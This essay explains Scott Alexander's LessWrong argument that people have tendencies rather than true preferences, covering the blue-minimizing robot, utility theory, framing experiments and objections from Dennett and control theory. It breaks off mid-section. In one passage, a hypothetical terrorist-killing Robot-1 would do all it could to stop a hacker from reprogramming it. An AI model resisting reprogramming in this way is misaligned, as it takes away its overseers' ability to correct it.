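# "Secrets of the Eliminati": Scott Alexander's argument that people have no true preferences

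## The robot that shoots at blue things, and the question it raised about people

Scott Alexander published the essay *Secrets of the Eliminati* on 20 July 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He argued that people have no true preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, and that "preference" is a label someone puts on the pattern afterwards. The essay builds on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, his thought experiment from earlier that month about a machine that, in his view, only seems to have a goal.

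### The thought experiment

The robot has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret, and its program is a single loop. It rolls forward, sweeps the camera around and computes the pixels' average red, green and blue values. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at where the camera found the blue, and then continues. Alexander reminds the reader twice that the program contains nothing else, because everything that happens later follows from how short it is.

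Anyone who watched the robot without seeing its code would assume it had a purpose. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells carrying a blue dye, or the US Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. Either way, the observer would call it a blue-minimizer, a machine for reducing the amount of blue in the world, and in ordinary surroundings that description predicts every shot. Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the source code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does, so it might well conclude, as the outside observer did, that the robot is trying to eliminate blue.

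Now the robot enters a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object five meters in front of itself. The camera passes over the projector and detects no blue, so the laser stays off. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires through it without effect, and it does the same on every later visit. A robot whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue would have shot the projector. Teaching the side module how holograms work changes nothing, because the module has no control over the loop that fires the laser.

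Next Alexander imagines putting a color-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot doesn't resist the person fitting the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, and it doesn't correct for the lens. It keeps firing at whatever registers as blue, which now means yellow things. The side module understands this. If it had earlier committed itself to destroying blue objects, it may be horrified and wonder why it can no longer work up the will to do so.

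The robot then asks for advice, in a joke aimed at LessWrong's regulars. Quirinus Quirrell, a Harry Potter villain, says robots care only about status and power and pretend to care about blue to impress allies. The economist Robin Hanson says the robot contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to take alternate days. Anna Salamon, who wrote on the same site about why people pursue their goals so badly, says robots are not automatically strategic and must learn techniques for staying on target. Alexander grants that each explanation is partly right. But all three advisers assume the robot has at least one goal, which it is faking, fighting over or pursuing badly. He thinks the mistake was calling it a "blue-minimizing robot" in the first place.

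One could say more carefully that the robot minimizes whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting a curve, meaning that the description is adjusted to fit every observation so far but explains none of them. The goal in the story belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, whose programmers wrote code that would serve that goal as long as no terrorist used a hologram projector. Alexander concludes that the robot itself is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A behavior-executor runs fixed responses to situations, with no represented goal behind them, whereas a utility-maximizer chooses actions by their expected outcomes, which it ranks with a utility function.

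Some readers denied that the robot is as goalless as Alexander claimed, and their objections are covered later. Even if he is right about the robot, the story alone can't show that people are the same. Alexander wrote the robot's program and left out the goal, but nobody has a program like that to inspect for a human being. The story shows only that behavior can look purposeful, and that an intelligent mind watching it from inside can sincerely believe in the purpose, even when the mechanism has none.

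### Utility functions and revealed preference

A utility function is a rule giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected number. "Expected" here means an average weighted by probability. A reader commenting under *Secrets of the eliminati* supplied a handy example. Two people both assign 1 to receiving $1,000 and 3 to receiving $100,000. For $10,000, the first person's number is 1.9 and the second's is 2.1. Offer each of them a choice between a certain $10,000 and a coin flip that pays either $1,000 or $100,000. The flip is worth

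0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

to both of them. The first person therefore flips the coin and the second takes the certain money. They rank the three sums in the same order, more money being better, and still choose differently, which is why a bare ranking is not enough once chance comes into it.

When do such numbers exist? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered a person choosing among gambles and set out conditions on the person's preferences, which textbooks now usually give as four:

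- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** A person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C, whatever C is.

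If all four hold, some utility function reproduces every choice, and it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Conversely, anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies all four, so a single violation rules out such a function.

The easiest violation to see is a cycle. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. A utility function would have to give tea a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than cocoa, and cocoa a higher number than tea. Tea's number would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible, so she has no utility function over drinks. Her preferences can also lose her money. Starting with tea, she pays a penny to swap it for cocoa, a second penny to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She now has tea again but three pennies less, and her preferences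 would lead her to make the same trades again.

The theorem's four conditions concern the pattern of someone's choices, not the machinery that produces them. A person who met all four would act *as if* she were consulting a table of numbers, though her brain might contain no such table. Alexander's complaint about the robot is about its machinery, so evidence that people's choices are orderly would not quite answer him. Nor would disorderly choices quite prove his point, since a brain might store goals and pursue them clumsily.

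Observers, though, mostly have only the choices to go on. A revealed preference is one inferred from what someone chooses rather than from what they say. If a man says he loves opera but spends every free Saturday at the football, an economist will tend to infer that he prefers football. Whoever first called the robot a blue-minimizer reasoned the same way, inferring a dislike of blue from its shots. In the hologram room, this method gives conflicting answers, because an observer would infer a dislike of blue from the shots but indifference to it from the untouched projector. Alexander thought that arguments about what people "really" want often have the same problem, and his main example in *Secrets of the eliminati* concerns the fear of death.

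### Reducing goals or eliminating them

Alexander opens that essay with two options for people who don't believe that souls, or anything else mental, are fundamental to reality. They can try to break mental states down into smaller parts, or they can stop talking about them. Breaking them down works well for a utility-maximizing AI, whose goals turn out to be lines in a computer program. It fails for the robot, because Alexander finds nothing in its program that looks even remotely like a goal. The robot seems to have one only when somebody generalizes from its behavior in a limited range of cases.

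Philosophers call the two courses reductionism and eliminativism. Reductionism about goals is the view that goals are real and consist of smaller parts, such as states of the brain. Eliminativism about goals is the view that nothing in the brain corresponds to what we call goals, so a good theory of the mind would drop them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* entry illustrates the difference with light and demons. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they corrected many old ideas about light, but nobody concluded that light did not exist. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome, however, contain nothing that one could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit, so the idea of demons was dropped.

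The usual reference for the eliminativist side is Paul Churchland's 1981 article "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes". Its target is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. A typical rule is that someone who desires X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it, will tend to do Y. Eliminativists such as Churchland treat folk psychology as a theory, so it could turn out to be false. They expect us to conclude that beliefs and desires don't exist, as we did with demons.

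The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a milder position with the example of weeds. Weeds exist, and gardeners are right to pull them up, but "weed" is a useless category for a botanist because it groups unrelated plants by whether people dislike them. Similarly, "preference" could refer to something real and still be the wrong unit for explaining behavior. Alexander's essay seems closer to this position than to the demon version. He describes eliminativists as holding that humans have nothing like goals "until you start looking at high level abstractions", which still allows for goals as abstractions. His claim was also narrower than Churchland's. In a comment under *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a later essay in the same series, he explained that he was avoiding language that implied beliefs exist because he was unsure about them, and that he had no strong opinion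 on the matter.

Psychology drew Alexander toward eliminativism more than philosophy did. Behaviorism, the school associated with John Watson and B. F. Skinner, explains what people and animals do by the rewards and punishments that followed their earlier actions, rather than by their wants or feelings. Skinner accepted that people have inner lives, but he considered thinking another behavior to be explained.

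### The series and its readers

Alexander signed these essays "Yvain". *The Library of Scott Alexandria*, a 2015 reading list, includes both the Yvain posts and his later, better-known writing on the blog Slate Star Codex. It describes the robot essay as "a parable on agency". Alexander planned the essay as the start of a series. He would first cover behaviorism, as one of the earliest theories to treat people as behavior-executors, then look very briefly at the debate over eliminativism, and finally ask why people feel as though they have goals and what they should do about it.

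*Secrets of the eliminati* comes near the end of the sequence, though its exact place is a little uncertain. The LessWrong Wiki's page *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists it fifteenth of sixteen, just after an essay on connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. But *Secrets of the eliminati* promises to explain connectionism "in the next post", which suggests it came first. The only other date available for comparison fits the wiki's order, since "To what degree do we have goals?", tenth on the list, went up on 15 July, five days before *Secrets of the eliminati*. Perhaps Alexander drafted the two late essays in one order and posted them in the other. The order hardly affects his argument about preferences, which uses no facts about neural networks.

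His readers had a practical reason to care whether preferences exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, worked at a research institute that aimed to create a "Friendly AI", a very powerful AI that would reliably act for the good of humanity. Many people on the site shared that hope. Such an AI would need some account of what is good for people, and nobody expected to be able to write one by hand. One alternative is value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior or statements.

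In 2004, Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). People want foolish things when they are ignorant or in a hurry, so an AI that granted their present wishes could do great harm. Under CEV, the AI would instead work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Value learning and CEV both require people to have wants for the AI to infer or extrapolate.

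Readers quickly raised this worry in the comments. Under the robot essay, one considered a robot whose aims concerned only its own crude model of the world. The reader noted that this "might sound hopeless for CEV", but took some comfort in the thought that humans are built differently. Under *Secrets of the eliminati*, another objected that eliminativism is fine for prediction but doesn't help us decide what to do or which utility function to give a Friendly AI. Alexander replied that evolutionary psychology doesn't supply that utility function either, but does give good reasons not to tell an AI to look for a universal moral law that all minds can see. He was less confident in his understanding of eliminativism and less willing to speculate about it. Still, one common proposal was to find out human preferences and act on them, and if those preferences "don't really exist in a coherent way",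 that seemed to him important to know. He added that the people seriously involved in the research probably didn't expect it to be that easy, but that a clear list of the ways in which it wasn't would still be useful to them.

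## Alexander's case: tendencies instead of preferences

### Dinner, death and ghosts

In *Secrets of the Eliminati*, Alexander recalls that a reader of the previous day's post had asked how to get a more accurate picture of one's true preferences. He replied, "I don't think there are true preferences." In his view, people have tendencies that vary with the situation, and they sort these into categories only afterward.

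Alexander's first example is dinner. If he eats at six every day for a week, he can truthfully summarize this by saying that he prefers to eat at six. But the preference doesn't explain why he ate at six on Monday or Tuesday, because it only summarizes those same dinners. A reader asked whether someone who eats at six because he sleeps worse after eating at eight does prefer six. It seems fair to say that he does. He would presumably move his dinner if his bedtime changed, whereas a man who ate at six out of habit might not, and we couldn't tell the two men apart from a week of dinners. So the example shows only that a regular pattern needn't have a preference behind it, not that it never does.

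Alexander's main example concerns death and cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that someone can later revive them. Supporters of cryonics sometimes argue that you would try hard to escape from a burning building, so you must strongly want to avoid death. They conclude that you are insincere when you say you accept death as a natural part of life, and that your reluctance to sign up for cryonics violates your own revealed preferences. Alexander reverses the argument. Declining cryonics is also a choice that reveals a preference, so if you won't sign up, you can't fear death very much and have little reason to run from the fire. He considers this an equally good argument, though he doubts that anyone except maybe Marcus Aurelius would take it seriously.

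Both arguments assume that people have a utility function, somewhere deep down, with a single term for death that they use in every decision. Alexander drops that assumption. A burning building makes people flee, but thinking about old age doesn't make them buy cryonics, and he sees no need to explain both with one attitude toward death. In his account, people then look at their own behavior and guess what they must think about death, usually with some thought for how that opinion will make them look. Those who want to be consistent may then change some of their other behavior to fit the guess.

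Some of his readers thought a single attitude could explain both choices after all. One pointed out that burning hurts, so the person fleeing may only be avoiding pain. Another replied that most people would also try to avoid a painless murder. Someone also suggested that people accept dying someday but don't want to die today, which would explain why they flee a fire but don't sign up for cryonics. The person who suggested this couldn't say whether it was a better description of people's behavior or the beginnings of a utility function. The question is awkward for Alexander because his argument works against a single fixed level of aversion to death but not against a more complicated function, such as one that weighs how difficult or expensive each escape is and how likely it is to succeed.

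The last example applies the same account to beliefs. A man knows that ghosts don't exist but is still uncomfortable in a haunted house. If his head contained a variable for belief in ghosts, it would inexplicably be zero while he talked to the Skeptics Association and one while he ran from a creaky staircase at midnight. Alexander explains him as a behaviorist would, by rewards and punishments. Thinking "I don't believe in ghosts" rewards the man by making him feel intelligent and modern, while staying near the staircase punishes him with fear. He learned the two responses separately, so they need not be consistent.

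This is only a sketch, since it assumes the fear without explaining why a creaking stair should frighten someone who knows better. One reader joked that he would run because he didn't believe in ghosts, since the noise would have to come from something real. Still, few people would accuse the frightened man of lying to the Skeptics Association, and the cryonics argument is an accusation of the same kind.

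### A network without separate beliefs

At the end of the essay, Alexander calls connectionism the most modern and exciting eliminativist theory and promises to explain how it helps justify behaviorist principles. Philosophers had already connected it with eliminativism. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from an assumption in everyday explanations of behavior, that each belief or desire is a separate item which can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose Alice went to her office, and she wanted both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about which of these desires moved her, or whether both did.

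Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small neural network to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which was not one of the sixteen.

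No part of this network stores the fact that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many connections, which also contribute to other answers. Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first throughout, and no one part corresponded to the added sentence. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used a particular belief to reach an answer. If human memory works the same way, the man in the haunted house has no variable for ghosts, and there may be no fact about which desire led Alice to go to her office.

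Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim. They thought it was too early to tell whether such models describe human memory. Critics doubted it, partly because people can learn a single fact, such as that their car keys are in the refrigerator, without the extensive retraining that the network would need. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that finding a hidden, separate encoding of each sentence would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers now face the same question about much larger networks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpreting AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes is important, and assesses how well current methods can do so.

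### Why people seem to have goals

If people run on tendencies, it is odd that everyone so naturally explains them by their goals. Alexander had addressed this in his essay of 15 July, using the computer game Civilization IV as an example. He imagines that the program controlling his opponent has thousands or millions of lines of code. Even if he could read and understand them all, he could never work out its next move by hand in a reasonable time. Yet he predicts its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win. He expects it to attack a city that he leaves undefended on the border, because capturing cities helps a player win, and to build pikemen if his army has too many mounted units.

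People predict each other in the same way. Anyone could confidently predict that Barack Obama, then the US president, wouldn't nuke Toronto the next day, because doing so would defeat his goals, even though nobody could calculate his actions from the state of his neurons. The habit is so strong that people apply it to things without minds, saying that water wants to reach the lowest level, or that the heart speeds up during exercise because it wants to supply more blood.

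Alexander accepts this shortcut for making predictions, but it fails when the behavior doesn't serve the supposed goal, as with the robot in the hologram room. He then suggests that people may use the shortcut on themselves. If so, they will expect to act like utility-maximizers and will be confused whenever they fail to do what would further their goals. He leaves open whether people do this and defers the discussion to the next day's post.

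Civilization IV may be a slightly awkward example for Alexander. Assuming that the opponent wants to win presumably works well because programmers designed it to win. He could say that the goal belongs to the programmers, as he said of the robot and the Department of Homeland Security. But humans have no programmers, and he denies that evolution, the nearest equivalent, has goals.

### The button test

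In the same essay, Alexander distinguished urges from something closer to a real preference. He had claimed earlier that people should side with their conscious aims and needn't bargain with their unconscious ones. Robin Hanson and others objected that a fair compromise would be better. Alexander answered that the unconscious has no more preferences to bargain over than a tornado does. To support this answer, he needed a way to tell a preference from an urge, and he took one from Yudkowsky's remark that the robot "doesn't seem to steer the universe any particular place, across changes of context".

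Alexander imagines that he is on a diet and feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. He would have no urge to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the store into his stomach. He would press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies without hesitation, even though he would then eat fewer of them. If somebody took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset when he remembered. He concludes that no part of him has the goal of bringing about a world in which he eats cookies.

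A boy called Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, reacts differently each time. He would press a button that made him an astronaut, but not a button that removed his wish to be one, because then he would never go to space as an astronaut. If somebody distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry later. Alexander concludes that conscious goals like Timmy's "behave to some degree as genuine preferences". The match is only partial, because conscious approval has little power over what people do. A person may believe that helping others is the most important thing in life and still give much less than half of their income to charity.

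One reader of the test doubted that anger was evidence of a preference, since an AI that wanted nothing except paperclips would not be angry when a supernova destroyed some of its factories. The two buttons don't depend on anger, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Another reader observed that the same desire can fail the test at one time and pass it at another. While preparing for a job interview, he would gladly be rid of his wish to browse a website, but he would welcome the wish once the interview was over. That suggests that being a preference is a matter of degree, and that the result depends on what else the person wants at the time. Even so, the test shows that Alexander's considered view is less blunt than "there are no true preferences", since it allows some wants to be more like preferences than others.

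### Bob's prison sentences

In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander proposes replacing preferences with tendencies. He imagines asking a man named Bob what punishment would be fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. Once Bob has forgotten the question, Alexander asks about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and Bob says five years. Bob gives the same two answers when asked again much later, so they are stable.

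Alexander guesses that Bob imagines the crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and picks a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. A homeless thief may call up more vivid images of crime. If so, Bob's answers will depend on many things, and someone could in principle write an equation for them, with terms for the thief's net worth, the amount stolen, how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether his local team won the pennant. The equation would predict Bob's answers as well as any utility function could.

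Alexander is still reluctant to call the equation Bob's preference, because Bob wouldn't endorse it if he saw it and would probably be horrified. Bob would also choose to have brain surgery to get rid of it, so it fails the same test as the urge to eat cookies.

When someone shows Bob both answers together, he could say that poor people deserve longer sentences than rich people. More likely, he says that he must have been prejudiced and changes the numbers so that the bigger theft gets the longer sentence. Alexander explains this without assuming a hidden true preference. Bob tends to give one answer in the first case and another in the second, and he also has tendencies toward consistency, fairness and compassion. He endorses fairness between rich and poor more strongly than he endorses either number, so he changes the numbers. He reaches reflective equilibrium when he has adjusted his conflicting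 tendencies until he endorses the whole set. Alexander writes that a tendency that has reached this state is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get", though Bob may still fail to act on it.

Philosophers usually describe reflective equilibrium in terms of judgments or intuitions, and a reader asked what Alexander gained by talking about tendencies. Suppose, the reader said, that I slap myself by reflex whenever I see the color red, and I can't stop even after deciding on reflection that I shouldn't. The tendency has survived my reflection, yet I surely don't prefer to slap myself. Alexander answered that he had no particular agenda in choosing the word, and that "intuition" suggested a belief to him while "tendency" suggested an action. The example does show that a tendency can survive reflection without being a preference, so his definition has to depend on whether the person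 endorses the tendency.

Alexander gives consistency no special authority. A common argument for it, like the example of the tea drinker's lost pennies, is that inconsistent people lose money. Suppose a man gives heads and tails each a two-thirds chance. He will think it fair to win $1 on heads and lose $2 on tails, and equally fair to win $1 on tails and lose $2 on heads. If he takes both bets, he loses a dollar however the coin lands. But he has to act on his probabilities to lose the money, and Alexander notes that people with muddled probabilities often refuse to bet. He had not yet accepted that consistency is best in every situation, and he treats it as one more tendency, which people endorse strongly because it is socially useful. For example, a police chief who admitted to freeing one thief out of friendship, and to not caring much about consistency, would soon lose the job.

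### Choices that change with the wording

Alexander says only that Bob's case is "not too different from what has been shown to happen in reality", and some readers thought Bob might not be inconsistent. One of them, who worked at a hedge fund, pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob pictured the same, he was comparing a violent crime with a nonviolent one. Options that differ only in their descriptions would be better evidence of inconsistency.

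Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, supplied the best-known case. They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Each of two separate groups read a different description:

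| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Chose the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, so the certain program is the same in both rows, and so is the gamble. No student answered both versions, so the experiment didn't show any individual reversing a choice. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain program under one wording and the gamble under the other.

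The result has held up, though the effect is usually smaller. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) gave 88,181 people in 47 countries one of the two wordings. They found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in an earlier international replication, and had predicted that the stress of the pandemic would make it larger. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* gives percentages for a somewhat different selection of people from the same survey. The certain program was chosen by 66.2% of those who read about lives saved and 36.5% of those who read about lives lost, a gap of about 30 points, compared with 50 among the students in 1981.

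An objection like the hedge fund worker's applies here too. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested this on 1,697 American adults, with choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. When complete descriptions gave both the good and the bad results of each option, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Incomplete wording seems to account for more than half of the gap, but about ten points remain. Most earlier studies with complete descriptions had found no effect, and DeKay thinks their small samples may be one reason.

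These results are evidence against the idea that people consult a fixed ranking of outcomes regardless of how a question is worded, but they don't show that people attach no value to outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem by how people value gains and losses. The step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. Similarly, saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. And 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. The wording determines whether people count lives saved, starting from everyone dying, or lives lost, starting from everyone living.

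Another of their experiments resembles Bob's change of mind. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better on both counts, but only 3% of people picked that pair. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered the two combinations to 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

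Seeing the whole problem settled the matter there, as it did for Bob, but it doesn't settle the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people don't want their preferences to depend on wording, but that in this case it isn't obvious which preference they should give up. Someone who would choose the certain program under one description and the gamble under the other may not endorse either choice more strongly. On Alexander's account, that person has two tendencies about the disease but nothing close to a preference yet.

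## The case that people do have goals

### One value for life, two different choices

A reader of *Secrets of the eliminati* thought ordinary expected utility could explain why someone would flee a burning building but not buy cryonics. For both choices, the reader multiplied the chance of a longer life by what a longer life is worth, then subtracted the cost of trying for it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a longer life is worth 1,000 to a woman. She thinks running from the fire gives her a 95% chance of one and costs her 1, in effort. She gives cryonics a 2% chance of working, and it costs her 50. If doing nothing scores zero, then:

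- Running from the fire: 0.95 × 1,000 − 1 = 949
- Signing up for cryonics: 0.02 × 1,000 − 50 = −30

On this account, someone can run from a fire and decline cryonics while placing the same value on life in both decisions. This clears them of hypocrisy as well as Alexander's account does, but it keeps a utility function with a single term for death, which he wanted to drop. Another reader suggested that a person might have several wants, such as to live, to conform and to procrastinate. In the fire, the wish to live acts more or less alone, but with cryonics the other two pull against it.

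The two accounts predict different things. With these numbers, cryonics becomes worth buying once its chance of working exceeds 5%. A woman who puts the chance at 20% gets 0.20 × 1,000 − 50 = +150, so she should sign up. A woman who still puts it at 2% should also sign up if the cost drops to 15, since 0.02 × 1,000 − 15 = +5. If Alexander is right that thinking about old age doesn't trigger cryonics-buying, better odds or a lower price might change very little.

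The comments contain a possible case of each kind. One reader was skeptical of cryonics and couldn't have afforded it anyway, which fits a calculation of odds and costs. Another said that thinking about death from old age did set off fleeing, and that if it had set off cryonics-buying instead, "I would probably have found a way to afford life insurance by now." (Life insurance is a common way to pay for cryonics.) That sounds more like a tendency than a calculation. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, though. A proper test would first record the odds people give cryonics and what it would cost them, then look at their later decisions.

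### Fitting a function afterward

Someone could defend the utility function by assuming that the second reader dreads the paperwork. If the dread has a utility of −200, even a 20% chance isn't enough, because 200 − 50 − 200 = −50. But if the only evidence for the −200 is that the reader hasn't signed up, that figure is just another way of describing the decision.

A similar trick works for any behavior. If you assign 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, the person has maximized utility. The same goes for the robot, or for a stone rolling downhill. Critics on LessWrong compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. You have to know what the person did before you can write down the function, so you can't use it to predict what they will do.

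This is consistent with the earlier result that the tea drinker with circular preferences has no utility function over drinks, because an outcome can instead be a whole history, such as "tea at ten past four, after giving up a coffee". The tea she starts with and the tea she ends with are then different outcomes and can have different utilities. We therefore learn very little from the claim that someone has a utility function until we fix what counts as an outcome and limit how many terms the function may have. The fire-and-cryonics sum meets this standard reasonably well, since it has one value for life, and we could ask about the odds and costs in advance.

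One reader asked whether an observer who didn't know the rules of Connect Four could discover its aim from a complete record of how perfect players move in every position. Another answered that the observer could try every possible goal, starting with the simplest, and see which one would produce those moves. "Get four in a row" would come up fairly early and would explain an enormous number of moves. A list of all the moves would fit equally well, but it would be as long as the record. A third reader doubted that this would work on people, who rarely play perfectly.

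### Goals as real patterns

A commenter under the same essay argued that people could have preferences even if nobody could find a goal anywhere in their brains. The commenter compared preferences to a red pixel in a JPEG image. The image has a red pixel even though no single bit in the file has the sole job of making that pixel red. Preferences might be spread across the brain in the same way. If so, the small network that stored "Dogs have fur" in no particular place would not be evidence against them.

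Distributed storage, as in a JPEG file, can explain why a preference is hard to locate, but not why it changes with the description. A JPEG gives the same red pixel every time someone opens it, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students gave different answers about the same disease depending on the wording.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defense of higher-level goals in his 1991 article "Real Patterns". One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. None of these rules is about movement, but a certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square farther along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without calculating the state of any cell, that after 400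 steps the glider will be 100 squares farther along the diagonal if nothing gets in its way.

Dennett held that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. We may accept a few errors in the description to keep it short. He thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in people's behavior. Alexander had already accepted part of this when he predicted his computer opponent's moves by assuming that it wanted to win.

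By Dennett's standard, Alexander is mostly right about the robot. "It fires at whatever looks blue" is as short as "It reduces the amount of blue", and it still holds in the hologram room, where the other description fails. But nobody has an alternative to describing people as having goals that is both short and accurate. The commenter with the JPEG challenged eliminativists to produce a model that reliably predicts better than treating other people as having preferences, which works most of the time. Alexander's list of tendencies is not yet such a model. He can say that a man flees fires and doesn't buy cryonics, but only after observing each tendency.

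Dennett also allowed that two people might see different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which pattern was right. So a defender of goals who follows him can't promise that there is always an answer to what someone really wants.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar position about beliefs in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in many ways in different circumstances, an idea he traces to Gilbert Ryle. When a person has only some of the dispositions that usually make up a belief, an observer should neither simply attribute the belief nor simply deny it. The man who runs from a creaky staircase but tells the Skeptics Association that ghosts don't exist might be such a case. If Schwitzgebel is right, beliefs consist of tendencies, so finding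 those tendencies is no reason to deny that people have beliefs. One could say the same of preferences, which would make Alexander's account a form of reductionism.

### The robot as a thermostat

Richard Kennaway, a reader whose earlier posts had helped Alexander understand the idea of the robot, raised a related objection in the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. He thought that denying the robot a goal because it runs a program was like denying it a goal because it is made of atoms. He thought goals were like rainbows, which still exist after physics explains them, rather than like kobolds, the goblins of German folklore, which are explained away because there turn out not to be any.

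He explained them using control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity near a target. The robot's quantity is the number of blue objects, and its target is zero. Any number above zero is an error, which firing the laser usually reduces. In his view, having a goal requires nothing more. The robot has no further goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects, though its designers might. A blue object that lasers can't damage would merely be a disturbance too strong for the robot to control.

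Alexander replied with a different machine, Robot-1, which does have a goal: killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make automobiles, Robot-1 would do all it could to stop him, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot, by contrast, lets anyone put a lens on its camera. He also pointed out that its program has no variable for the number of blue objects and simply fires when it sees blue.

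Kennaway answered that a room thermostat taken off the wall also looks like a device that only closes a switch at one temperature and opens it at another. On the wall, it keeps the room at a steady temperature, which you can see only by looking at the thermostat and the room together. But he added that if there is a candle beside the sensor, the rest of the room will get colder while the sensor stays at the same temperature. The candle seems to do to the thermostat roughly what the hologram does to the robot. Each machine responds to its own sensor reading, and we describe it as controlling something in the world because the reading usually matches what is there.

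By the end, the disagreement was mostly about what should count as a goal. Alexander accepted that the robot has goals in Kennaway's sense, but restated his thesis as the claim that such goals "are not context-independent and reflective". This is much weaker than claiming that the robot has no goal at all, and it's harder to extend to humans. Kennaway held that people have a hierarchy of control systems, in which higher ones set the targets for lower ones, and that they drop a lower goal once it stops serving a higher one. For example, a driver who wants to get home will give up on the usual road if it is closed. Alexander still wondered how the theory would explain why an animal that has never wanted heroin can, after some exposure, choose it over food.

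Another reader proposed a test for context-independence. X is probably a goal if a person can use "promote X" to decide what to do even in unfamiliar circumstances, but not if the person only has rules for a few common situations. The reader suspected that people might pass this test for some of their ethical beliefs and fail it for much of their ordinary behavior, which is close to what Alexander found in his examples of the cookie and the would-be astronaut.

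### Does rationality go too?

One reader asked whether Alexander's argument makes all of LessWrong's claims about rationality false or meaningless, or whether someone could restate them in terms of tendencies. A rational agent acts sensibly given what it believes and wants, so if there are no beliefs or desires, it seems there are no rational agents either.

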